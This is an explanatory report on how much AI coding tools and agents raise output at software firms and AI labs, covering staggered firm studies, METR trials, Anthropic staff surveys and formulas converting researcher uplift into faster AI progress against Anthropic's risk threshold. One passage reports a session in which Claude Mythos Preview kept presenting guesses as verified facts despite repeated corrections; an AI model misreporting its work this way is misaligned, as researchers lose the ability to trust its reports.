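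Firms that adopt AI differ from firms that don't, so comparing them directly could be misleading. Chen and Stratton instead compared firms that adopted at different times, using a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and a similar firm waits until September. If code output between February and June rises by 15% at the first firm and 5% at the second, Chen and Stratton would attribute the extra ten percentage points to AI. This works if the two firms would otherwise have followed the same trend. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing often depends on how long security checks and legal approval take, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. But a firm that expects a busy year might hurry the approval along.

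Coding assistants, which suggest code as an engineer works, had small effects, and only the 9% increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents had larger effects, increasing lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These are averages for whole firms, including engineers who rarely used the tools, so the effect on a regular user was probably larger.

To measure final output, Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and whole projects that firms marked as finished in Jira, a widely used program for tracking work. A task counted only when its code was in use. Both measures rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were too small to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out a gain of more than 12%. Firms may have been finishing the same number of tasks as before, but bigger ones. To check this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict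 how long each task would take an engineer, and found no sign that tasks had grown.

This result does little to undermine Kwa's formula. With β = 0.5, a 30% increase in lines of code would raise output by 14%, just above the limit of 12%, and a 23% increase in pull requests would raise it by 11%, which is below the limit. The study does count against treating growth in code as equal growth in output.

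### How gains shrink on the way to a release

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of individual developers, found that much more of the gain from AI was lost between writing code and shipping it. The study combined public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub with Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table gives its estimates of developers' activity after they adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

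| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Applied to this 17.3-fold increase in lines of code, Kwa's formula would predict about 4.2 times the output, but the number of releases was only 1.3 times as high. To match the releases, the formula would need an exponent of about 0.09 instead of 0.5, and an eightfold increase in code would then give an uplift of only 1.2. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring output from lines of code, but 1.2 is not a good estimate for Anthropic. Developers can put more into each release instead of releasing more often, so the number of releases understates the gain. On the other hand, more releases need not mean more useful software. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of the four app marketplaces they examined,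 but no increase in total use of new apps in any of them.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, whereas Kwa inferred a value of at least 0.5 between coding and other research work. The two estimates measure somewhat different things, since reviewing and releasing software are different from choosing experiments. If the elasticity for research were also 0.25 and coding became ten times as fast, Kwa's equations imply that a researcher who used her time well would write about 3 times as much code and get about 2 times as much research done. If she wrote 8 times as much code, she would be spending time on it that would be better spent on other work. So research output can double even with strong bottlenecks, if coding becomes fast enough.

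### Code review as a bottleneck

In the firms Chen and Stratton studied, the delay arose largely in code review. After the firms adopted agents, reviewers had more code to review, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

These two effects multiply. Suppose a team's reviewers have 100 hours a week and spend an hour on each change. If agents raise the number of changes from 100 to 123 and each takes 10% longer to review, the reviewers need about 135 hours. In 100 hours they can review only about 91 changes, fewer than before the team had agents. In practice the team would move people from coding to reviewing, which would use up some of the time saved on coding.

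A company can also have AI review code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The company nearly reached the target after ten months. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. The lighter review had done no measurable damage by April 2026, since engineers did not have to undo or repair merged changes more often than before.

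The target was public, so engineers had a reason to produce more pull requests whether or not they were useful. He and colleagues found little sign that engineers were splitting work into smaller pieces, the most obvious way to raise the count, since the added pull requests were larger and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes. But people were examining the code less closely, which the company's own measure of success could not show.

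AI may not be responsible for all of this change. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers in projects that had adopted agents with 228 in projects without agent activity. Reviews became faster and less detailed in both groups. That suggests a broader shift in how developers work, although some developers in the second group may have used AI tools that left no trace in the project.

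### How much carries over to AI labs

The percentages from ordinary firms are almost certainly too low for a leading AI lab. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026 and include firms that had only just bought the tools. Savelieva (2026) estimated in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* that Microsoft engineers who took up agents in early 2026 merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. By then, Anthropic's engineers were merging several times as much code as in 2024.

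He and colleagues give two reasons to expect larger gains at labs. Pull requests per developer rose by about 12% when developers started using AI, but reached 1.5 times the earlier level as they gained experience, and lab staff have used these tools longer and more heavily than almost anyone. The gains were also concentrated in newer codebases and barely present in old ones, and leading labs such as Anthropic are young companies. But the company in the study placed no limit on spending and was keen on AI, so its results already reflect favorable conditions.

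Research also has different bottlenecks from commercial software. A script for a one-off experiment may never need a colleague's approval, so code review will slow exploratory research less than it slows product development. But someone still has to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. Anthropic says its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. More code helps staff test those ideas but not necessarily choose among them.

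The study by Wilmers and colleagues suggests that people's attention is already scarce at Anthropic. In interactive sessions, agents spend about 80% of the time waiting for a person, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. If people responded no faster, even agents that worked instantly would finish these sessions only 1.25 times as fast (1/0.8). The waiting may do little harm, because the person is often busy with another agent. But the share of sessions that staff devoted to managing agents, such as writing instructions or monitoring their work, rose from 10% to 22%. Technical staff who don't manage people also spent 16% more time in meetings than a year before.

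Such figures could help to test Kwa's estimate. If researchers now spend much less than half their time coding, σ is below 1 and other work is a serious bottleneck. If they spend more, code has been replacing other work. The rise in meetings suggests that they spend less, although part of the rise may reflect a larger company. Comparing a survey of how researchers divide their time now with calendars and work records from 2024 would narrow the estimates of both σ and β.

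The closest thing to a direct test on research comes from outside AI research. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial in which the company gave Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. After six months, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than any of the studies of software firms. However, the trial tested an offer of free access rather than heavy use, and the difference in use was modest. Of those with access, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. Six months is also a short time to finish a social science paper. Some of the extra projects may yet become papers, or the researchers may have started more projects than they have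 time to finish.

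## Anecdotes and staff estimates of productivity

Randomized trials take months, and few take place inside AI companies. Claims about AI's effect on research therefore often rest on what lab staff report about their own work. Some reports are anecdotes about a single case, and others are survey answers estimating how much more staff get done with AI.

An anecdote can show that something happened at least once, but it usually leaves out how the case was chosen, how many other attempts failed, and what would have happened without AI.

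### Stories from Anthropic

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors in its API (the interface other software uses to access Claude) a thousand times rarer. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years.

As a claim about capability, this is impressive and fairly easy to believe. Four working years are about 8,000 hours, or ten hours per fix, which is a reasonable time for tracking down a bug in someone else's code. Anthropic itself presents the fixes as work that would not have happened otherwise, so without Claude the errors would have remained and engineers would not have spent four years on them. Claude therefore did not save the company four years of engineering, though many readers will take the story as a claim about that kind of impact.

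The value of the fixes therefore depends on how much Anthropic and its customers benefit from fewer errors. It is presumably more than the cost of the computing and the engineer's supervision, but less than the cost of four years of an engineer's work, since Anthropic had not thought the problem worth that much. That range is wide, and Anthropic doesn't report how common the errors were. A thousandfold reduction could be from one failed request in a hundred to one in 100,000, which customers would notice, or from one in a million to one in a billion, which they wouldn't. The fixes also made a product more reliable, which is different from speeding up research.

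Another story in the same report has a firmer counterfactual. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days. Anthropic had to fix the crashes, so someone would have done this work by hand, and Claude saved most of that time. But one incident is a poor guide to how much time Claude saves in a typical week, and Anthropic chose this one to illustrate its most open-ended category of tasks. That May, about a quarter of sessions in this category did not clearly succeed without corrections.

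The Anthropic employee who had written no code for about five months was making a claim about adoption. It shows that at least one person at the company can do their job without writing code by hand, but not what the job is, and a manager might not write code anyway. It also doesn't show how much the employee gets done. They could be four times as productive, or they could be spending the day repairing an agent's mistakes. Nor is it clear how many colleagues could say the same, because the quotation comes from internal discussions, where the people whose habits have changed most probably have the most to say.

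Anthropic followed up several claims, made in the first weeks of internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, that the model had independently made a major research contribution. In its system card for the model, a document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports that each contribution was real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind. In some cases Claude had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the full timeline made it less clear who deserved the credit. Anthropic focused on positive claims, so it was unlikely to find AI contributions that staff had overlooked. Its findings are still a good reason to be cautious about stories of AI discoveries from a new model's first weeks.

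Anecdotes of failure need the same care, because a skeptic could collect enough of them to make a model look useless. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) describes a session in which Mythos Preview kept presenting guesses as verified facts, even after a researcher had corrected it about four times and it had written itself notes about the problem. Anthropic found this session among the worst-scoring 1% of 1,454 sessions, or about 15 sessions, so readers can tell that it is an extreme case. Anthropic's success stories would be much more informative with a similar denominator.

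### Anthropic's staff surveys

A survey asks many people the same question, so it relies less on a few striking cases. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive as a result. They estimated that a year earlier they had used it in 28% of their work and been 20% more productive.

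Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked how Claude affected people's productivity and offered answers such as "I get 40-60% more done in the same time". Fourteen percent of respondents chose the top answer, which was more than 100%. To calculate an average, Anthropic had to assign a number to each answer, and the top one could mean anything from slightly over twice the output to ten times.

"More done" also includes tasks that were not worth doing before, which made up 27% of the work respondents did with Claude. If these percentages are shares of output, these extra tasks made up about 16% of all their work (27% of the 59% done with Claude). For every unit of work they would have done without Claude, respondents now did 1.5 units, of which 0.24 were extra. Almost half of the 50% gain would then be work that nobody would otherwise have done.

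The sample may also have favored enthusiasts. Of the 132 respondents, 68 answered posts in the company's Slack channels, and the other 64 were among 207 people the researchers messaged directly. The questionnaire began by asking for the respondent's name, so staff were telling their employer how useful they found its main product. Anthropic acknowledges that this may have inflated the answers and recommends collecting such data anonymously. It also reports that merged pull requests per engineer rose by 67% when its engineers adopted Claude Code. That makes a 50% gain more believable, but the number of pull requests doesn't measure the value of the code changes.

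A March 2026 poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams produced a far higher estimate. The median respondent estimated producing around 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, according to *When AI builds itself*. The Opus 4.7 system card says the poll asked people how much more they had produced in the past week than they would have without access to AI models, on core projects that their team would have pursued anyway. The options were 1x, 1.25x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x, 5x, 10x, and 20x or above.

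The list did not include 4x, so with 130 answers, the median could be 4x only if exactly half the respondents chose 3x or less and the other half chose 5x or more. Both system cards instead describe the figure as a geometric mean, an average suited to multiples. If that is right, the median respondent probably chose either 3x or 5x, which would be very different findings.

This poll was better worded than the August survey, because limiting the question to projects that would have gone ahead anyway should exclude extra work. But respondents were told that a quick estimate was fine, and anyone who had not made meaningful use of the model was asked to skip the poll, so it left out people who had tried the model briefly and found it no help.

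Anthropic expects the true gain in March was "somewhat lower" than 4x, because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic is more skeptical in the system card, where it does not expect quick answers to such a question to be reliable, particularly when staff may now do different kinds of work than they did when models were weaker. It considers the poll more useful for tracking changes over time. It still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

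Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which appeared before Anthropic published the poll's question, distinguishes two of the things the result could mean. A gain of 4x could mean that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI. It could also mean a researcher uplift of 4, as if staff did everything four times as fast. The second claim is much stronger, because last week's work probably included many tasks that people took on only because AI made them easy. The piece's low-confidence guess was a researcher uplift of about 1.55, well below Kwa's later estimate of 2.5, which was based on the growth in Anthropic's code.

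Anthropic's system cards also describe a survey of 18 staff about what Mythos Preview could not yet do. One respondent thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents. The numbers for the previous model had fallen this way, apparently because respondents came to understand the question better.

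### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

The best-known evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them comes from a trial METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They listed the tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The two groups of tasks should therefore have been about equally hard, so a difference in how long they took would be due to AI.

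Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by about 20%.

The slowdown result is now out of date. It applied to developers using early-2025 tools on code they knew so well that AI could add little, and agents can now complete far longer tasks. The developers' misjudgment of AI's effect on their speed may persist with newer tools, because it is a finding about people. But 16 people are a small sample, and developers who have since spent a year working with agents may be better or worse at judging the effect.

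It is also unclear how to use the finding to correct a newer estimate, such as the 4x in Anthropic's poll, because two methods give different results and the trial provides no reason to prefer either. A gain of 4x means work takes 25% of the time it would take without AI. Adding the trial's error of 39 percentage points gives 64%, a gain of only 1.6x. Alternatively, the developers' tasks took 1.49 times as long as they believed (119/80), and dividing 4x by 1.49 gives 2.7x.

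### The follow-up trial

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% among the returning developers (confidence interval: a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by an estimated 4% among the 47 new developers (a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include a slowdown, but METR believes both estimates probably understate the benefit of AI.

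The trial required people to do about half of their tasks without AI, and many no longer wanted to. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

For example, a developer might have eight tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI would cut the total time by 67%, from 56 hours to 18.4. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the trial would measure a cut of only 10%.

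Other features of the trial made the results harder to interpret. METR had reduced the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken. METR thinks that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the bias. But those missing probably included the heaviest users of AI, who most resemble the staff of an AI lab.

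METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) that its new data suggest that recent models "cause material acceleration". This is probably true, but the trial's estimates are weak support for it. To interpret the trial, METR had to rely partly on conversations with participants and on their expectations about the tasks they had held back, although its previous trial had shown that developers' impressions could be badly wrong.

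The developers' reluctance to take paid work without AI is evidence that they find it useful. However, they may value it for making work more pleasant as well as faster. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

Neither trial measures the effect of late-2026 tools. The 19% slowdown is more than a year out of date, so it doesn't show that AI still slows developers down, and the 4% and 18% gains are probably too low even for the tools METR tested. METR is considering other designs, including shorter, better-paid experiments and giving everyone the same tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would prevent people from holding back individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

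### Speed and value

Even if people knew exactly how much time AI had saved them, they would not know how much more valuable their work had become. Suppose an academic works 40 hours a week and AI doesn't help with her usual work. One week she spends four of those hours using AI to build a website that would have taken her 120 hours by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 156 hours (36 + 120), so she can truthfully report that AI made her 3.9 times as fast (156/40).

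But she would never have spent 120 hours on a website, so it must be worth less to her than 120 hours of her usual work. She chose to spend four hours on it, so it is presumably worth at least four. If it is worth six, her week was worth 42 hours of her usual work instead of 40, and AI made her 1.05 times as productive. Time saved is a good measure of value only for tasks that people would have done anyway. It overstates the value of tasks that became worth doing because of AI, which is why Claude's 800 fixes were not worth four years of engineering.

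By contrast, counting only the tasks that people would have done anyway understates the gain in value. By that measure, AI did nothing for the academic, although she now has a website she thinks was worth making. The gain usually lies between the two measures, and the gap between them grows as people change what they work on.

METR tried to measure AI's effect on both speed and value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Respondents included software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. One question asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3x. Three other questions asked about value, and their medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x. One of these asked how many people with the same skills but no AI a team would need to hire to replace the respondent.

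| Survey | Respondents | What it asked about | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | How much more they get done in the same time | 1.5x (average) |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 130 people from research teams | Output in the past week on projects they would have done anyway | About 4x |
| METR, February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Speed: how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI | 3x (median) |
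| METR, February–April 2026 | The same 349 | Value of their work compared with having no AI | 1.4x to 2x (medians) |

The rise from 1.5x to 4x between Anthropic's two surveys is not reliable evidence of a trend. The company asked different groups different questions, and the highest answer option in the first survey was "more than 100%".

METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys have overestimated their gains because they were thinking of the tasks they do now, many of which they would not have attempted without AI. The wording of the March poll should have prevented this, but people who answer a Slack poll quickly may miss some of its conditions. If respondents were describing speed rather than value, and the ratio of speed to value in METR's survey also held at Anthropic, a 4x gain in speed would correspond to a 1.9x to 2.7x gain in value.

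METR's value figures may also be too high. Two of the value questions should have produced about the same answer but did not, which suggests that people find such questions hard. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

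METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR leans weakly towards the explanation that this made them more realistic. They may instead have overcorrected, or AI may be less useful for the kind of work they do.

As a check on these answers, METR asked how much pay people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary. This suggests that respondents consider the tools very useful, but it can't confirm a particular productivity multiple, because employers get most of the benefit when their staff produce more.

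### A survey used to show low risk

High estimates make an AI company's products look good, but low ones can help it argue that a model is not yet dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated R&D, citing, among other evidence, a survey of how its staff used its models.

In its May review, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticized the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. Coarse questions are a particular problem because they can hide large differences in productivity. If a survey asks only whether a model could replace a junior researcher, staff may answer no whether AI has made their lab 1.2 times or 3 times as productive.

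METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. The surveys in Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, according to METR, so a single response made up more than 5% of the total.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the nonpublic evidence its reviewers saw, including the survey questions and details of Anthropic's follow-up with participants. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

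### Why surveys are still worth running

When a company has not released a model, its staff may be the only people who know how much it helps. Outsiders can usually extrapolate from public models, but this works badly when the new model is much better, as Mythos Preview was in April 2026. Redwood Research complained that Anthropic's 4x figure was nearly the only direct public evidence of how much the model was speeding up research, and that the company had not explained what the figure meant. Redwood was arguing for better surveys, and Anthropic published the survey question in its next system card.

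Surveys are also cheap and quick. A lab can survey its staff within days of giving them a new model, whereas a trial can take so long that people have replaced the tools it tested by the time the results appear, as happened with METR's first trial. People can also report things that company records barely capture, such as whether AI helped them abandon a bad idea early.

Both METR and Redwood Research would change who answers the surveys. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, because they have more practice judging what a tool is worth to the company. Redwood Research would prefer to hear from employees who have thought carefully about the different meanings of uplift, even if they are not a representative sample. It would also like a third party to run the surveys, ideally in the same way at every company. An outside surveyor could promise staff anonymity, which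 would reduce the pressure to praise the company's product.

METR would also like to survey the same people again to compare their predictions with their later reports. In March 2026 the median respondent estimated the gain in value at 2x and expected it to be 2.5x a year later. If the same people report 2.5x in March 2027, their answers will have been consistent, but they could have been too high both times.

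METR's most demanding proposal is for a lab to ask staff how much money they would need to give up AI for a month, then test their answers by taking the tools away from some of them. A lab that did this could also compare what those people expected to finish during the month with what they finished.

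## From faster researchers to faster AI progress

The *progress speed-up* is the factor by which AI systems improve faster than they would without AI help. An accurate figure for how productive a lab's staff have become is not enough to calculate it. The calculation also requires deciding what "productive" means and estimating how much progress depends on researchers' work rather than computing power, and each step can change the result a great deal.

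### Four meanings of "4x more productive"

Anthropic's staff estimated a 4x productivity gain for Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research responded by distinguishing four things that such a number could measure. The four can differ widely, even for a single lab.

In a hypothetical lab, each researcher used to finish one project a week, with 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work. AI cuts the coding to 5 hours, so a project now takes 25 hours of the researcher's time. She spends 37.5 hours a week on projects and finishes 1.5 of them. In the remaining 2.5 hours, she has agents build dashboards that would have taken her 100 hours by hand and that add almost nothing to the research.

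| Meaning | Question | Answer for this lab |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone working faster | Without AI, how many times as fast would staff have to do everything to make up for losing it? | 1.5x |
| More people | Without AI, how many times as many similar staff would the lab need? | More than 1.5x, perhaps 2.25x |
| The same week's work without AI | How many times as long would last week's work have taken? | 4x (160 hours/40 hours) |
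| Fraction of work done by AI | How much of the work did AI do? | 81% (130 of 160 hours' worth) |

The first of these is researcher uplift, which Greenblatt calls serial labor acceleration. The 160 hours in the third row consist of 60 for the projects and 100 for the dashboards. AI wrote the dashboards and the projects' code, which together would have taken 130 hours by hand. If the researcher skipped the dashboards and took Friday afternoon off, the 4x would fall to 1.6x and the 81% to 50%, but the lab would learn just as much.

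The figure for more people is higher because increasing the number of researchers helps less than increasing their speed by the same factor. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* illustrates this with a robot factory. No number of extra engineers would double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because improving it takes several rounds of finding, making and testing changes. Faster engineers finish each round sooner, while extra engineers can try more changes in each round but still have to wait for the results before starting the next. The 2.25x in the table assumes that a lab needs four times the staff to match a staff working twice as fast. A lab whose research is easy to divide among people would need fewer.

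Anthropic's 4x does not fit cleanly into any row. The March poll behind it covered output on projects that would have gone ahead anyway, which should exclude the dashboards, but respondents had to decide for themselves what producing four times as much would mean. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has since used the number in a fifth sense, as a measure of coding uplift.

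That choice affects the group's forecasts. One of its methods predicts when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, a milestone the group calls Automated Coder. The method takes today's coding uplift, subtracts 1, and assumes the remainder doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches about 20x. One forecaster set the current uplift at 2x after weighing Anthropic's 4x against other evidence, including a private estimate from Greenblatt of 1.7x for AI R&D labor as a whole. With that forecaster's doubling time of five months, coding uplift would reach 20x in about 21 months, or about 13 months if it started from 4x.

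Greenblatt thought a researcher uplift of 4 was very unlikely and believed well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5. Learning that it was 4 would have shortened Greenblatt's median forecast for Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3 years. The forecast would have changed mainly because AI would have been further along than it seemed, and only slightly because Greenblatt would have expected faster progress afterwards.

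### Two steps from researchers to AI systems

Greenblatt also offers a way to convert researcher uplift into a progress speed-up. The first step concerns research progress, meaning better algorithms and training methods, which depends on both researchers and the computing power they have for experiments:

research progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

Every quantity is a multiple of what it would otherwise have been. The exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt assumes that a lab with researchers working *X* times as fast and *X* times the computing power would make research progress *X* times as fast. The formula is another Cobb-Douglas function, with researchers and computing power in place of code and other work.

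If researchers speed up fourfold and computing power stays the same, research progress is 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. The researchers have ideas four times as quickly but must test them on the same chips. They still gain because they can use the extra thinking time to choose better experiments and catch mistakes before a run starts.

The second step is needed because AI systems also improve when a company trains them with more computing power, and faster researchers do not give a company more chips. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to larger training runs. Only the first part speeds up:

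AI progress = 2/3 × research progress + 1/3

A researcher uplift of 4 therefore makes AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. To double the speed of AI progress, research would have to go 2.5 times as fast to make up for the third of progress that has not sped up, which requires a researcher uplift of about 5.3. Greenblatt's own guess for Mythos Preview is an uplift of about 1.55, which would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

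The conversion applies only to researcher uplift, so it gives the wrong answer for other kinds of 4x. Suppose the 4x is a coding uplift and researchers used to spend half their time coding. In Kwa's simplest model, which relates code to research output, researcher uplift is then 2, the square root of 4, and AI progress is about 1.3 times as fast. The result is the same if 4x means that AI helps as much as quadrupling the staff, and quadrupling the staff helps as much as doubling everyone's speed. For the lab with the dashboards, where 4x is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, researcher uplift is 1.5 and AI progress is about 1.17 times as fast. A reported 4x can therefore mean that AI progress is 17%, 30% or 75% faster, depending on what it measures.

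### How much the constants matter

The exponent of 0.55 and the two-thirds figure are both judgments. Greenblatt also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and acknowledges that using them makes a big difference.

| Exponent on researcher uplift | Research progress at 4x uplift | AI progress at 4x uplift | Uplift needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.52x | 1.34x | 21x |
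| 0.55 | 2.14x | 1.76x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.64x | 2.09x | 3.7x |

With an exponent of 0.7, an uplift of 4 would more than double the pace of AI progress. With an exponent of 0.3, the same uplift would raise the pace by only about half, and doubling the pace would take a larger uplift than anyone has reported. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling, so two people who agree on how much AI helps researchers could still disagree about whether a lab had crossed it.

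The split between research and training runs matters somewhat less. If research accounted for half of AI progress instead of two thirds, a 4x uplift would make AI progress about 1.6 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 7.4x.

One way to choose an exponent is to imagine the change in reverse. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare hypothetical companies with the same total computing power but different numbers of researchers and different amounts of time to work. They argue that anyone who expects a company with fewer researchers and less time to make much less algorithmic progress should also expect one with many fast automated researchers to make much more.

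The same trick works for the exponent. If everyone at a lab worked at a quarter of their present speed but kept all their chips, the lab would lose about a third of its research progress with an exponent of 0.3, a little over half with 0.55, and about 62% with 0.7. Someone who finds one of these losses much more believable than the others has a reason to prefer that exponent, though this is still an intuition about a lab that has never existed. The effects of slowing down and speeding up may also not be symmetrical, because very slow researchers would leave chips idle, while very fast ones would have to wait for them.

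Two limits of the formula matter for the dispute with Anthropic. Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about 30-fold. It also describes the pace of progress at one moment and leaves out diminishing returns (later improvements tend to be harder to find than earlier ones).

### Stopping one step early

The second step of the conversion is easy to forget. Kwa's simplest estimate of researcher uplift, based on the growth in Anthropic's code, was 2.83. Kwa then converted this to about 1.77 (2.83^0.55) with Greenblatt's formula to explain why Anthropic could report less than a doubling. But 1.77 is the speed-up in research progress alone. AI progress also comes from larger training runs, and with those included it would be about 1.5 times as fast (2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3).

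On these assumptions, the same omission makes Anthropic's threshold look closer than it is. Kwa estimated that reaching it would take an uplift of about 3.5, and thought this could happen within a year or so. An uplift of 3.5 would double the speed of research progress, but AI progress would be only about 1.67 times as fast. Doubling the speed of AI progress would take an uplift of 5.3.

Anthropic's wording makes the mistake easy to make. Its system card for Mythos Preview sets the threshold at doubling the pace of AI progress, and elsewhere describes it, roughly, as "compressing two years of AI R&D progress into one". If the second phrase refers only to research, Kwa's 3.5 is the right number. But the first phrase is closer to the formal definition in Anthropic's safety policy, and it seems to include everything that makes models better.

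Kwa does not find it reassuring if AI's contribution falls short of the threshold, because the threshold includes only the acceleration that AI causes. Computing power is tripling every year, which by the formula multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year (3^0.45) without any help from AI. If a lab's computing power grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, its research would be about 5.1 times as fast by this measure, but AI would account for only a doubling.

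That 5.1 probably overstates how much research would speed up, because improvements would also have become harder to find. But people outside the lab would have to cope with the total pace of progress, whatever its cause. Anthropic excludes progress not caused by AI because it wants to detect a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and hiring or buying chips could trigger a threshold based on total progress.

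### The "order of magnitude" dispute

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic combined the 4x figure from its staff with its best estimate of the "elasticity of progress to researcher output", the percentage by which progress rises when researchers' output rises by 1%. It concluded that overall progress was less than twice as fast. It added that doubling the pace of progress in this way would take uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about 40x. In August, Anthropic still put its research at less than twice the earlier pace, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

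Anthropic did not publish the elasticity, but the 40x figure implies a rough value. If progress equals uplift raised to some power, and an uplift of 40 doubles progress, the power is about 0.19. The observed 4x uplift would then make progress about 1.3 times as fast.

Greenblatt was very skeptical. If the 4x is a researcher uplift, AI progress becomes twice as fast at an uplift of 5.3x under Greenblatt's formula and, by Greenblatt's account, at around 8x under the AI Futures Project's model. Even with the lowest exponent Greenblatt considers plausible, the doubling comes at 21x. At 40x, the main version of the formula would make AI progress more than five times as fast, although Greenblatt doesn't trust the formula that far. Anthropic therefore seemed to be making safety decisions with a model much less cautious than any public one. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish the model, even informally,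 or to let outsiders review it in private.

Both could be right if Anthropic meant that progress will double when staff report an uplift of around 40x in its survey, a reading to which Greenblatt responded "fair enough". If staff answers mostly reflect a general impression of how helpful the model is, a reported 40x could correspond to a much smaller researcher uplift. For instance, if staff report 4x when researcher uplift is really 1.55x, the true gain is about 18% of the reported one (0.55/3). If that ratio held at higher levels, staff would report an uplift of 5.3x as about 24x, which is six times the figure Anthropic observed and not far from an order of magnitude higher. Nobody knows whether the ratio would hold, since people who can barely judge a fourfold gain are unlikely to be good at judging a 24-fold one.

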